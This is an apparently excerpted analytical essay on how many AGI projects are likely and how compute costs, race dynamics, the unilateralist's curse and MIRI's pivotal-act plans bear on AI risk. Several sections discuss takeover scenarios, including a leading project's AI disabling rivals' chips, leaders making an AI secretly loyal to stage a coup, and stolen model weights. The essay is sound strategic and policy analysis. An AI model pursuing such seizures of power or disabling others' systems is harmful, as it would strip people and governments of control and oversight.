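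This showed that leading developers were using more computing, but not that they needed to. The stronger evidence came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), also at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. When they used compute efficiently, and neither data nor model size held the model back, the loss followed a simple curve:

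L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a fitted constant. Each time compute increases tenfold, the loss falls by about 11%. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

The curve made a large investment easier to justify. A company could train a series of small models, extend the curve fitted to their losses, and predict the loss of a model a hundred times more expensive before paying for it. It couldn't predict the model's abilities as well, because loss doesn't measure them directly, but larger models did turn out to write, translate and program much better.

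The same formula can support the opposite conclusion about the number of projects. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute, so returns diminish steeply. A project with a tenth of the leader's compute ends up with a loss only 12% higher. High costs would exclude that project from AGI only if the 12% difference were decisive, perhaps because some crucial ability appears only below a certain loss. The difference may be decisive, but the scaling law doesn't show that it is.

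Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers had been wasting much of their compute. With the same compute used for DeepMind's largest language model, which had 280 billion parameters, they trained a model a quarter of the size on more than four times as much text, and it performed better. DeepMind published the result, so every competitor could use compute more efficiently too.

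Estimates in dollars came from the research group Epoch AI. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 (plausible range 2.0 to 3.1). The estimates include energy and the share of the hardware's value that each run used up. If the trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

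A newcomer's costs also depend on whether it can rent chips. By the same study's estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4 used up about $40 million of hardware and energy, but the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. A project that can rent the chips for a few months pays something closer to the smaller amount, plus the owner's profit, while one that nobody will rent to, because it is secret or its country is under sanctions, faces the larger one. Salaries add to both amounts. Research staff, including their equity, made up between 29% and 49% of the total cost of developing the leading models that Cottier and colleagues examined.

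Expensive training also leaves a project with enough computing power to run many copies of its model, which Sandberg's account of the hardware-limited case leaves out. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per connection for each token (a word or part of one), and running the finished model takes about two. A project that trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore use the same computers to generate 30 trillion tokens in the next 100 days. At 100 tokens a second, that is enough for about 35,000 copies running continuously, though the real number would be lower because chips run models less efficiently than they train them. High training costs thus give the single-leader version some support that it didn't have when people pictured one AI filling one supercomputer, because the first project to pay for an AGI would also get a large workforce.

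### How long the barrier lasts

Research since 2023 has estimated the speed of the access effect that Pilz and colleagues described. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further, so a threefold annual fall in cost is a reasonable round number.

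If a system costs C today, a newcomer has a budget of B, and the cost of matching the system falls by a factor r each year, the newcomer has to wait

t = ln(C / B) / ln(r) years.

If a system costs $100 million and its cost falls threefold each year, a project with a $1 million budget could afford it after ln(100) / ln(3), or about 4.2 years. The wait is about 6.6 years if the cost halves each year, and 2 years if it falls tenfold.

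By then, if its cost grows 2.4 times a year, the largest training run will cost about $3.9 billion, up from $100 million. The newcomer's wait also gets longer with each new generation. If the leaders build a system for $240 million a year from now, a newcomer with $1 million will have to wait 5.0 years after it appears to afford an equivalent, and 5.8 years for the following year's system.

Serious competitors don't have fixed budgets, however. Suppose a rival always spends the same fraction of what the leader spends, and both get the same savings. The leader's spending grows 2.4-fold a year and each dollar buys three times as much effective compute as the year before, so its effective compute grows 7.2-fold a year. The rival's lag is then the time it takes effective compute to grow by the ratio of the leader's budget to the rival's.

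| Rival's budget as a share of the leader's | How far behind the leader |
|---|---|
| Half | 4 months |
| A tenth | 14 months |
| A hundredth | 28 months |
| A thousandth | 42 months |

On these numbers, spending ten times as much as a rival gives a project a 14-month lead. Few organisations can spend even a tenth as much as the leader, so the cost of computing supports fairly well the claim that only a few projects could build advanced AI at first. But it gives the leader little time over a rival with half its budget, and it doesn't permanently keep smaller projects from reaching any level of capability. If the first AGI costs $10 billion and nothing else changes, the wait for a project with $100 million is still 4.2 years, because it depends only on the ratio between the two budgets.

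The table may be too optimistic for rivals. It assumes that everyone gets the savings, but companies now publish much less about their methods than DeepMind did in 2022. The savings may also be smaller for small projects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the measured gains came from changes that help more as models get larger, and that small models had improved much more slowly than people assumed. A newcomer with $1 million might therefore wait much longer than 4.2 years.

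A follower such as DeepSeek can skip many of the leader's experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used most of its research computing in the previous year for experiments and other work rather than the final training of released models. The leader therefore spends more in total than its published training costs suggest, while a follower might spend little more than its published costs.

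The barrier would last longer if newcomers couldn't buy chips at any price. At that point, cost becomes a matter for governments, which is how Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) treat it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

### The price of using a model

The price of using AI has fallen faster than the cost of training it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question.

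The 13-fold figure measures what a customer pays for an answer, so it doesn't belong in the formula for catching up, where it would cut the 4.2-year wait to 1.8 years. It reflects smaller models, better chips, more efficient software and competition between sellers, and somebody still had to pay for the training. A company that buys millions of cheap answers hasn't become an AGI project, because the seller can raise the price, refuse certain requests or close the account.

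However, cheap access to AI helps people who want to build a competitor. They can rent AI to make up for scarce staff, and they can train their own model on a better model's answers, which takes much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. Sellers can forbid this in their terms, but collecting answers to copy a model looks a lot like ordinary heavy use.

Three American companies now make the strongest public models. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) ranked Google's new model third, behind one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, come from Chinese developers and trail the best public models by some months. They are further behind the best models overall, because the leading companies have stronger ones that they haven't released.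 In the table, a lag of four to seven months corresponds to spending between a third and a half as much as the leader. The Chinese developers probably spend less than that, so they must be using their computing unusually well, or saving some of it by learning from the leaders' models and papers. Musk was right that competing with Google would take billions of dollars a year, but OpenAI raised the money, and so did Anthropic, which was founded after he wrote that everyone else was heading for irrelevance.

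## Why fewer projects looked safer

High costs are a reason to expect few projects, at least at first. Many of the people who expected few projects also wanted few, because they thought a small number would be less likely to rush and more likely to reach an agreement. This preference is in some tension with the forecasts, since someone who is sure that only three projects can ever build AGI has no reason to campaign against a fourth.

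Some people wanted fewer projects because they feared there would be many. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred, he expected cheaper computers to keep adding to their number. Others wanted fewer projects because they expected a single AI to end up in control. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes how people reason if they expect this and also think that aligning the AI takes extra work. They try to build that AI first, and give up only as much safety as winning requires. They have to give up more when there is more competition, so each new rival adds to the danger.

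People also mix forecasts with wishes when they argue about national races. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims: that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage, that the United States could get it soon, and that trying to get it is still the best choice once rivals react. The second is a preference. People usually argue about the fourth and assume the other three.

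### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known mathematical argument for preferring few projects, using a model with five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of teams | Two or more |
| c | A team's capability, which chance decides, with every value equally likely | 0 to µ |
| µ | The highest possible capability | Above 0 |
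| s | The level of safety a team chooses | 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds another team's success | 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster) |

The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

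A team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety. That is little compared with the possible differences in capability when µ is 10, but more than any possible difference in capability when µ is 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In their simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. It also loses ε/n, because there is a 1/n chance that it builds the AI, which is now more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

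s = µ / (en),

and teams choose total safety if µ is at least en. With µ and e both 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. This is bad for the teams too. By the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each of the five can expect 0.04, compared with 0.2 if they all took full precautions.

If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses a safety level of s = c / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Weaker teams therefore take more risk.

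If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. Suppose the leader's level of safety is s. To overtake it, the second team would have to be less safe by more than Δ, which would give it a payoff of less than s − Δ. Losing gives it (1 − e)s. The second team stops trying to win when s − Δ equals (1 − e)s, so the leader can raise its safety to s = Δ/e without being overtaken. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3, and there is a 70% chance of disaster.

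The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas when enmity is at its maximum of 1.

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% | 10% | 22% |

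Adding teams usually increases the danger, but not always. Armstrong and colleagues write that when teams know nothing, extra teams always increase the danger. By their own formula, this is true only once the number of teams exceeds µ/e. With µ at 10 and e at 1, the risk is zero for two to ten teams and rises to 9% with an eleventh.

When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, five teams are safer than two. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. When everyone's capability is public, more teams are always less safe, because the average gap between the top two, µ/(n + 1), shrinks as the number of teams, n, grows.

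Lower enmity always helps. With five teams and µ at 4, halving enmity cuts the three risks from 20% to 0%, from 33% to 4%, and from 45% to 27%, about as much as going from five teams to two. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and sharing technology as well as merging teams.

The model assumes that every team knows how to be completely safe and only has to be willing, so a team with no rivals would always choose s = 1 and never cause a disaster. A real project might have no competitors and still not know how to align its AI. The model also ends with the first AI, so it assumes the single-leader version. Armstrong and colleagues choose the number of teams rather than derive it, so they give a reason to prefer few teams without giving any reason to think there will be few.

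Their most surprising result is that ignorance is safest. They thought the AI research of 2013 was close to that case, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. The leading companies can now learn much more about one another from public rankings of models, although they also hold back stronger models. Newer theory suggests that secrecy also carries risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can see whether the other has slowed down. The paper also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed, which supports the older worry about the number of projects.

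### When one mistaken project is enough

Having more projects could be dangerous even if nobody is competing. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and make a bomb possible. He vowed to tell no one, and others may have done the same. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and shared his idea with colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

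Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate a general problem. Suppose that n people could each take some action on their own, that all of them want what is best for everyone, and that the action is in fact harmful. Each estimates its value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If each has a probability p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

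1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 5%, the chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 23% with five people and about 92% with fifty. The average of fifty estimates would probably be very accurate, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic one.

These figures assume the errors are independent. AI projects read the same papers and run similar safety tests, so they will probably make some of the same mistakes. The table keeps each project's chance of error at 5% and varies how much of the error they share, assuming errors follow a normal distribution.

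| How the errors are related | Five projects | Fifty projects |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 23% | 92% |
| Half of the variation is shared | 17% | 47% |
| Identical | 5% | 5% |

If all projects make the same mistake, reducing their number doesn't help. People who think AGI is too dangerous to build mostly don't start AGI projects, so the projects that exist are unusually optimistic. This means p is probably higher for them than for experts in general. Bostrom and colleagues similarly point out that a vote only among those able to act leaves out people who chose not to acquire the ability.

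The formula also applies when any one project can block an agreement. If a safety agreement needs every project to sign and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of fifty projects will refuse. Bostrom's paper on openness gives the example of an AI that needs six more months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A large enough pool of close competitors will probably include one that won't wait.

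But the remedies that Bostrom and colleagues propose don't require a smaller group. People can share their reasoning, hold a vote or defer to the law. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, which they did at Asilomar the next year. People can even correct for the problem without talking to one another, by acting only if the action looks clearly good. In one version of the model, each person in a group of two should act only if they estimate the action's value to be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and in a group of four the threshold rises to one standard deviation. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people often wrongly assume the curse applies to every kind of agent.

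Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that a bias toward acting alone was useful. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses the same objection to challenge their whole argument.

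### The nuclear precedent

The Manhattan Project was a ready-made example of a dangerous technology that few could build. It cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars, and a bomb needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large industrial plants could make. Eighty years later, only nine states have nuclear weapons. Someone who applied this example to AI would expect it to be enormously expensive, possible for only a few governments, and dependent on a scarce material that inspectors could watch.

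Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept much of the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. They expect superintelligence to be so expensive that only rich states that control AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories can build it, which means the United States with its allies and perhaps China. They say the case for racing also depends on AI changing the balance of power suddenly, as the bomb did.

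Software is much easier to copy than a bomb. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out and published how a hydrogen bomb works, but readers would still have needed plutonium to build one. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still had to build the factories. Someone who steals a trained AI model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Katzke and Futerman think a capable state might manage such a theft despite strict security, and close much of the gap at very little cost.

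Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, but ordinary businesses buy them in huge numbers. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips a project needs for a given level of performance, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has never fallen nearly as fast.

Having only a few builders didn't prevent a nuclear arms race. Mateusz notes that the Manhattan Project and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led the Soviet Union, and later others, to build their own weapons. A single AI project could have the same effect, or a worse one. Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival might attack American data centres before the project was finished, and that putting everything in one secure place would make the attack easier. They also point out that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, could act without people, in which case threatening its owner with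 retaliation would be no protection.

They still think states could avoid the race. If superintelligence is as dangerous as they argue, each state would prefer to hold back if it was confident the other would too, so the main difficulty is verifying that the other has. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which uses a two-player model in which either side can choose a moratorium, also argues that self-interest could lead countries to choose one. Two governments can check on each other far more easily than fifty can, so this is an argument for having few projects, provided they cooperate.

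### The case for wide distribution

Some people in AI safety were more afraid of too few projects than too many. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described a disagreement in the field over how open AI research should be, and thought people had good reason to fear concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values.

OpenAI initially favored distributing AI widely. Its announcement of 11 December 2015 called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced this wording the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it the next day. In the version now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015), the phrase ends at "as possible", without "safely". The announcement also promised that OpenAI would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

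Elon Musk said at the time that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group had an "AI superpower". Sam Altman compared a dangerous AI to Dr. Evil, according to Elektor Magazine. He thought that many AIs would together contain the bad ones, just as people do because most of them are good. On this view, some projects can fail as long as the good AIs are together stronger than the bad ones.

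OpenAI soon changed its promise. By the time it had 60 full-time staff, the goal on its mission page was for AGI's *benefits* to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". A single builder could keep that promise by sharing the proceeds, but keeping the original one would have required letting other people have the AI itself.

The main objection to a single project is that nobody could stop it from abusing its position, and sharing the proceeds would not address this. Forethought argues that a merger of all the Western projects would leave fewer outsiders with both the expertise to detect wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. The project's leaders could more easily make its AI secretly loyal to them. With no competitors, they would also be under less pressure to sell access to their best systems, so everyone else would be weaker. Laws could require audits and open sales, but a powerful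 enough project might ignore them. Katzke and Futerman add that this danger exists in democracies too, since the few people who controlled a superintelligence would be much better able to stage a coup.

Competition can also make AI safer. Rivals have reason to look for flaws in one another's systems and may publish safety research to appear more responsible. A single project might not end racing, because its own teams could compete.

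Even voluntary cooperation among a few projects has a drawback. In an earlier, 2013 version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas acknowledge that teaching people to defer to their group can help harmful groups. A criminal cartel is weaker if each boss is ready to leave whenever he disagrees. Similarly, AI companies that learn to coordinate on safety may find it easier to coordinate against the public.

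Bostrom gives several replies to the case for distributing AI widely. Having many AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will protect people, just as competition among modern humans didn't help the other human species. If developers share their code, their AIs may all have the same flaw. Sharing research could even help a small group take control, if computers are already powerful enough and the group supplies the one idea that everyone else is missing.

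### What each side would have to show

In an invented example with both dangers, each project has, as before, an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins everything. Each project's leaders also have an independent 30% chance of trying to seize power, but one project whose leaders refuse is enough to stop the rest.

| Number of projects | At least one causes a catastrophe | All the leaders try to seize power | Either |
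|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% | 34% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% | 17% |
| 4 | 19% | 1% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | Almost 0% | 64% |

Three projects are best on these figures, only slightly ahead of two. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% per project, the best number is four. If the chance of a power grab is 5% instead of 30%, one project is best, but only barely. *AI centralization and the One Ring* likewise suggests that several projects instead of one could remove much of the concern about power. So the fear of concentrated power is a strong objection to a single project but a weaker one to a handful.

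People who want few projects have to show that one bad AI could do irreparable harm even if good ones exist, that keeping others out wouldn't provoke a more dangerous race, and that somebody could hold the remaining projects to account. People who want wide distribution have to show that defenders could contain a dangerous AI with resources similar to their own, and that extra competitors wouldn't make the race so close that nobody could spend six months on safety.

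Both arguments assume that projects fail independently. If every AI has the same flaw, an extra project adds little risk and no protection.

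## Pivotal-act plans and the leading project they require

For most of its history, MIRI planned around one careful project that would build advanced AI first and use it to protect everyone from the AIs that came later. Its researchers changed their minds about what this AI should do and who should build it, but their plans always required the leader to be someone they trusted. Few other plans in the field depended so heavily on the strongest form of the few-projects assumption, in which a single project leads.

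### Building a friendly AI first

When MIRI opened in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, its founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. They had dropped that assumption by about 2003. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described what they hoped to do instead, which required a team to raise money, recruit people, work out how an AI could rewrite itself without losing its purpose, and switch it on before anyone else "throws something together that only does recursive self-improvement".

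The title refers to the purpose Yudkowsky had in mind for the AI. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred would give him box B, because Fred would ask for it if he knew more. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what humanity would ask for if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and to act where those wishes agreed. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and harmlessly.

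The programmers would get no more say than anyone else, partly for fairness and partly because Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over who wrote the program. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who feared their own mistakes and wondered how to advise an atheist American writing the same kind of AI. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless. They might tell him to consult the considered wishes of all humanity, and then they ought to take the same advice. If every careful project reasoned like this, it might not matter much which one won, though Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether two such projects would agree.

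He didn't expect to meet a second one soon. In 2004, he wrote that there were "only a handful of AI projects that might dabble", and that as far as he knew, at most one was cautious enough. But he also wrote that dabblers were in plentiful supply and that Moore's law made their job easier every year. He therefore expected no lasting barrier to new projects, and the plan was urgent because the field would become crowded.

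### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky (2008), in his chapter on AI and global risk, sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a legislature or the world's governments. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to finish a particular task. Raising $100 million is hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than pushing through global political change.

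Which kind of strategy can work depends on how much a single AI can do, which Yudkowsky regarded as a natural fact that nobody can choose.

| What AIs can do | Strategy | Who has to get it right |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI can't cause a catastrophe alone, and a majority of friendly AIs can protect people from a minority of bad ones | Majoritarian | Most projects |
| The first AI can't cause a catastrophe alone, and one friendly AI, with help from human institutions, can hold off any number of bad ones | Local and easy | One project, though it needn't be the first |
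| The first AI past some threshold can destroy humanity if it is unfriendly or protect it if it is friendly | Local and very hard | The first project |
| One bad AI can destroy humanity despite the friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building more | Unanimous | Every project, indefinitely |

Yudkowsky planned mainly for the case in which everything depends on the first project, because he thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely. Researchers would then have to succeed only once, in one place, but on the first try. He thought humanity was doomed if only a unanimous strategy could work, because someone would eventually fail to cooperate.

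He didn't claim to be certain about the jumps. He thought that if none came, people could switch to making most AIs friendly, and the technical work would still be useful. But a plan designed for slow progress would fail catastrophically if a jump did come. This difference is a good reason to do the research early, but it doesn't justify every part of the plan. A project that has spent years keeping secrets and hoping to be the only one left may find it hard to switch to a strategy that needs most of its rivals to cooperate.

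### The conversation of 2013

On 27 October 2013, Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, met Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, to find out what MIRI was doing and why. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist there, also took part. In MIRI's edited transcript (2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He added that the work didn't have to happen at MIRI, but whoever did it would need far more concern for safety than any existing project had.

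Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should be thinking mainly about building its own AI or about producing research for others to use. Yudkowsky had never had much hope that MIRI could approach an AGI project thirty years later and hand it results that would make its AI safe. He thought a friendly AI could reuse parts of a carelessly built one, but probably not its overall design. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, whose designers choose a different structure from the one they would use if they only wanted to solve the problem with the least effort. He thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs.

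So the careful project had to take a slower route than its competitors and still arrive first, which restricted its choice of designs. In the conversation, Amodei and Steinhardt thought people could plausibly build an AI that only answers questions. Yudkowsky replied that a version with no goals at all might be possible, but it would take fifty years longer than a friendly AI. Muehlhauser remarked that several approaches would become available if somebody persuaded the whole world to stop building AI. Without such a pause, a design that took an extra fifty years was useless however safe it was, because another project would finish first.

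In a separate summary of the disagreements, MIRI (2014) recorded that Karnofsky expected many of the hardest problems to become easier once people had better AI tools. Yudkowsky feared that by then it might be too late. Karnofsky and Amodei also thought it was fairly easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. If Karnofsky and Amodei were right, a majoritarian strategy had better prospects than Yudkowsky believed, and there was less need for one project to save everybody.

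### Whether the plan was serious, and whether it was wise

In a video from 2011 or earlier, Yudkowsky says that someone has to build a friendly AI and that the institute is the one to do it. Muehlhauser was less keen. When he and Yudkowsky rewrote MIRI's mission in early 2013, they agreed that it would build such an AI only "as necessary", and Muehlhauser hoped it would never be necessary. Some people who entered the field later nonetheless assumed that nobody had really meant to build an AI that would govern the world. One of them had taken the idea for a thought experiment that exposed flaws in a design by imagining it with unlimited power.

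Wei Dai, a programmer who had opposed the plan as early as 2004, argued in 2025 that it had been a bad plan even without the later evidence that alignment is very hard. He argued that a small team working fast and in secret can't trust its own checks, however often it repeats them. Cryptographers have published security proofs, invited everyone to find mistakes, and learned years later that an assumption was wrong. He also knew of no fair process by which such a team could decide what to do with its power. In his view, MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world if its ideas had come close to working.

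Wei Dai instead proposed delaying AI and using embryo selection or cloning to produce many more researchers as able as John von Neumann. Yudkowsky had considered human enhancement at the start of his career and chosen AI because he didn't expect enhancement to arrive in time. In the 2008 chapter, he refused to rely on a strategy that would fail catastrophically if AI arrived before enhancement.

Defenders of the old plan gave two main replies. The first was that a team can try to solve the problem and not build the AI if it fails. The second was that somebody would build superintelligence anyway, since it needs ideas more than computing power, and that a large international project would have the same blind spots and give just as much power to a few people. The first reply works only if the team can tell when it has failed, which Wei Dai doubted. The second is stronger, but only for people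 who think delay is hopeless. It also depends on computing costs not keeping most projects out, which was easier to believe in 2004.

### From an AI that governs to an AI with one task

MIRI's transcript of the 2013 conversation shows that Yudkowsky had already moved coherent extrapolated volition "off to the side" because it was too difficult for the moment. He described an intermediate stage in which an AI's makers think they know what it should ultimately do but doubt that they can get it right the first time. He said they should use whatever abilities the AI has to escape from that situation, rather than to remake the galaxy. This is close to what he later called a pivotal act.

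Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment that Yudkowsky helped create, defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The long timescale excludes acts that are merely useful, such as publishing a good safety paper that doesn't change whether humanity survives.

The word "positive" was added later. Researchers first used "pivotal" for any event that settled the outcome, including an AI that killed everyone, but found that this left them without a clear term for only the good events. By late 2021, they were using "pivotal act" only for good outcomes and calling the bad ones existential catastrophes. On this definition, nobody can be sure an act is pivotal until they know how it turned out. If two projects each disabled all their rivals and one then lost control of its own AI, only the other would have performed a pivotal act. Critics of the idea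 usually mean the attempt, whatever its result.

Yudkowsky distinguished a Sovereign, which runs the long-term future by its own judgement, from a Task AGI, which does a limited job for its operators. Between about 2014 and 2017, MIRI switched from aiming for a Sovereign to aiming for a Task AGI. A Sovereign must have the right values, because it may be impossible to correct later. A Task AGI can know little about human values as long as it does its job, causes no serious side effects and lets people switch it off. It might need to understand engineering very well but would hardly need to understand people. Its operators could leave the philosophical questions until they had more time.

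The change made the alignment problem easier but the project harder for other people to trust. Yudkowsky had designed coherent extrapolated volition so that people would have little reason to fight over who built the AI. A Task AGI does what its operators tell it, so everyone else has good reason to care who the operators are.

Discussions of pivotal acts are mostly vague about what the AI would do, sometimes on purpose. The AI might help people run human minds as software, so that trusted researchers could do a thousand years of thinking in a short time, or it might give its owners a defence strong enough to stop hostile superintelligences from arising. Yudkowsky's best-known example is disabling the world's AI chips. He uses it to show how much power a pivotal act would take and doesn't propose it as a plan.

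In a late 2017 fundraising statement, MIRI reasoned backwards from the result it wanted. It argued that humanity needs a stable period in which to decide on its long-term future without the danger that somebody's AGI will kill everyone. Reaching that period would require a new protective technology to end the "acute risk period", and MIRI thought the most likely way to develop one was with a Task AGI. Somebody would therefore have to build a minimal aligned AGI, with only the abilities needed for the job, which would take what MIRI called a strategically adequate project.

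### What an adequate project needs

Yudkowsky described such a project in "Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects", written in November 2017 and made public in 2022. He wrote that the project needs trustworthy people in command, the ability to keep its research closed, strong security against theft, a commitment to the common good, technical leaders who habitually look for ways their system could fail, and enough resources to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious projects.

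Together, the two documents imply that five things must be true, most of which would be false if there were ten nearly equal projects.

| Premise | Version of the assumption | What goes wrong with ten nearly equal projects |
|---|---|---|
| A careful project is ahead | Single leader | A careless one is more likely to be ahead, unless most of the ten are careful |
| Its lead is long enough to make its AI safe | Single leader | The next project may be only weeks behind |
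| Its secrets hold | Single leader | Rivals already know most of them, and can find the rest for themselves |
| The act stops all later projects | Lasting barrier, which the leader creates | Nine other teams know how to start again |
| Its leaders are willing to act | Controllable set | Reaching one group of leaders isn't enough, because any of the ten might act |

None of these premises requires a small field, but a long lead is much less likely in a crowded one. In a hypothetical case, each project finishes at a random time within the same two years, and only one is careful. The table shows the chance that the first project to finish is far enough ahead of the second, and the chance that it is also the careful one.

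| Extra time needed for safety | Two projects: long enough lead | Two projects: and careful | Ten projects: long enough lead | Ten projects: and careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 77% | 38% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 6 months | 56% | 28% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| 12 months | 25% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

With ten projects, Yudkowsky's one-year lead almost never happens. Even these figures overstate the plan's chances, because they treat the careful project as being as likely as any other to finish first, although it has chosen the slower route.

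Secrecy can help a project keep a lead, and in 2018 MIRI followed its own advice by making most of its new research "nondisclosed-by-default". But if every project is secretive, the leading project can't tell whether it is a year ahead or a week ahead. If it is a year ahead but guesses a week, it may skip safety work it had time to do.

Pivotal-act plans also require leaders who are willing to act, and the leaders of a single project might be too timid or too bound by law to do so. If there are ten projects, the worry is instead that one of them will act when it shouldn't, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

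### Critch's objection to the intention

Andrew Critch, a University of California, Berkeley researcher who had earlier worked at MIRI, thought the plan did harm long before anyone could carry it out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) criticised people who believed that the only or best way to reduce the risk was to help an aligned AGI team forcibly shut down all other AGI projects, even if non-violently. He argued that this belief harms the institutions that hold it, and was glad that the successful AI laboratories didn't seem to share it.

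His main point was that a company can't prepare to shut down its competitors without alarming both them and governments. Frightened rivals are less willing to cooperate on safety and have more reason to hurry. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* similarly argues that if people think one AGI might take over, those who stand to lose have a reason to attack before it can. It concludes that such a takeover must not even become plausible.

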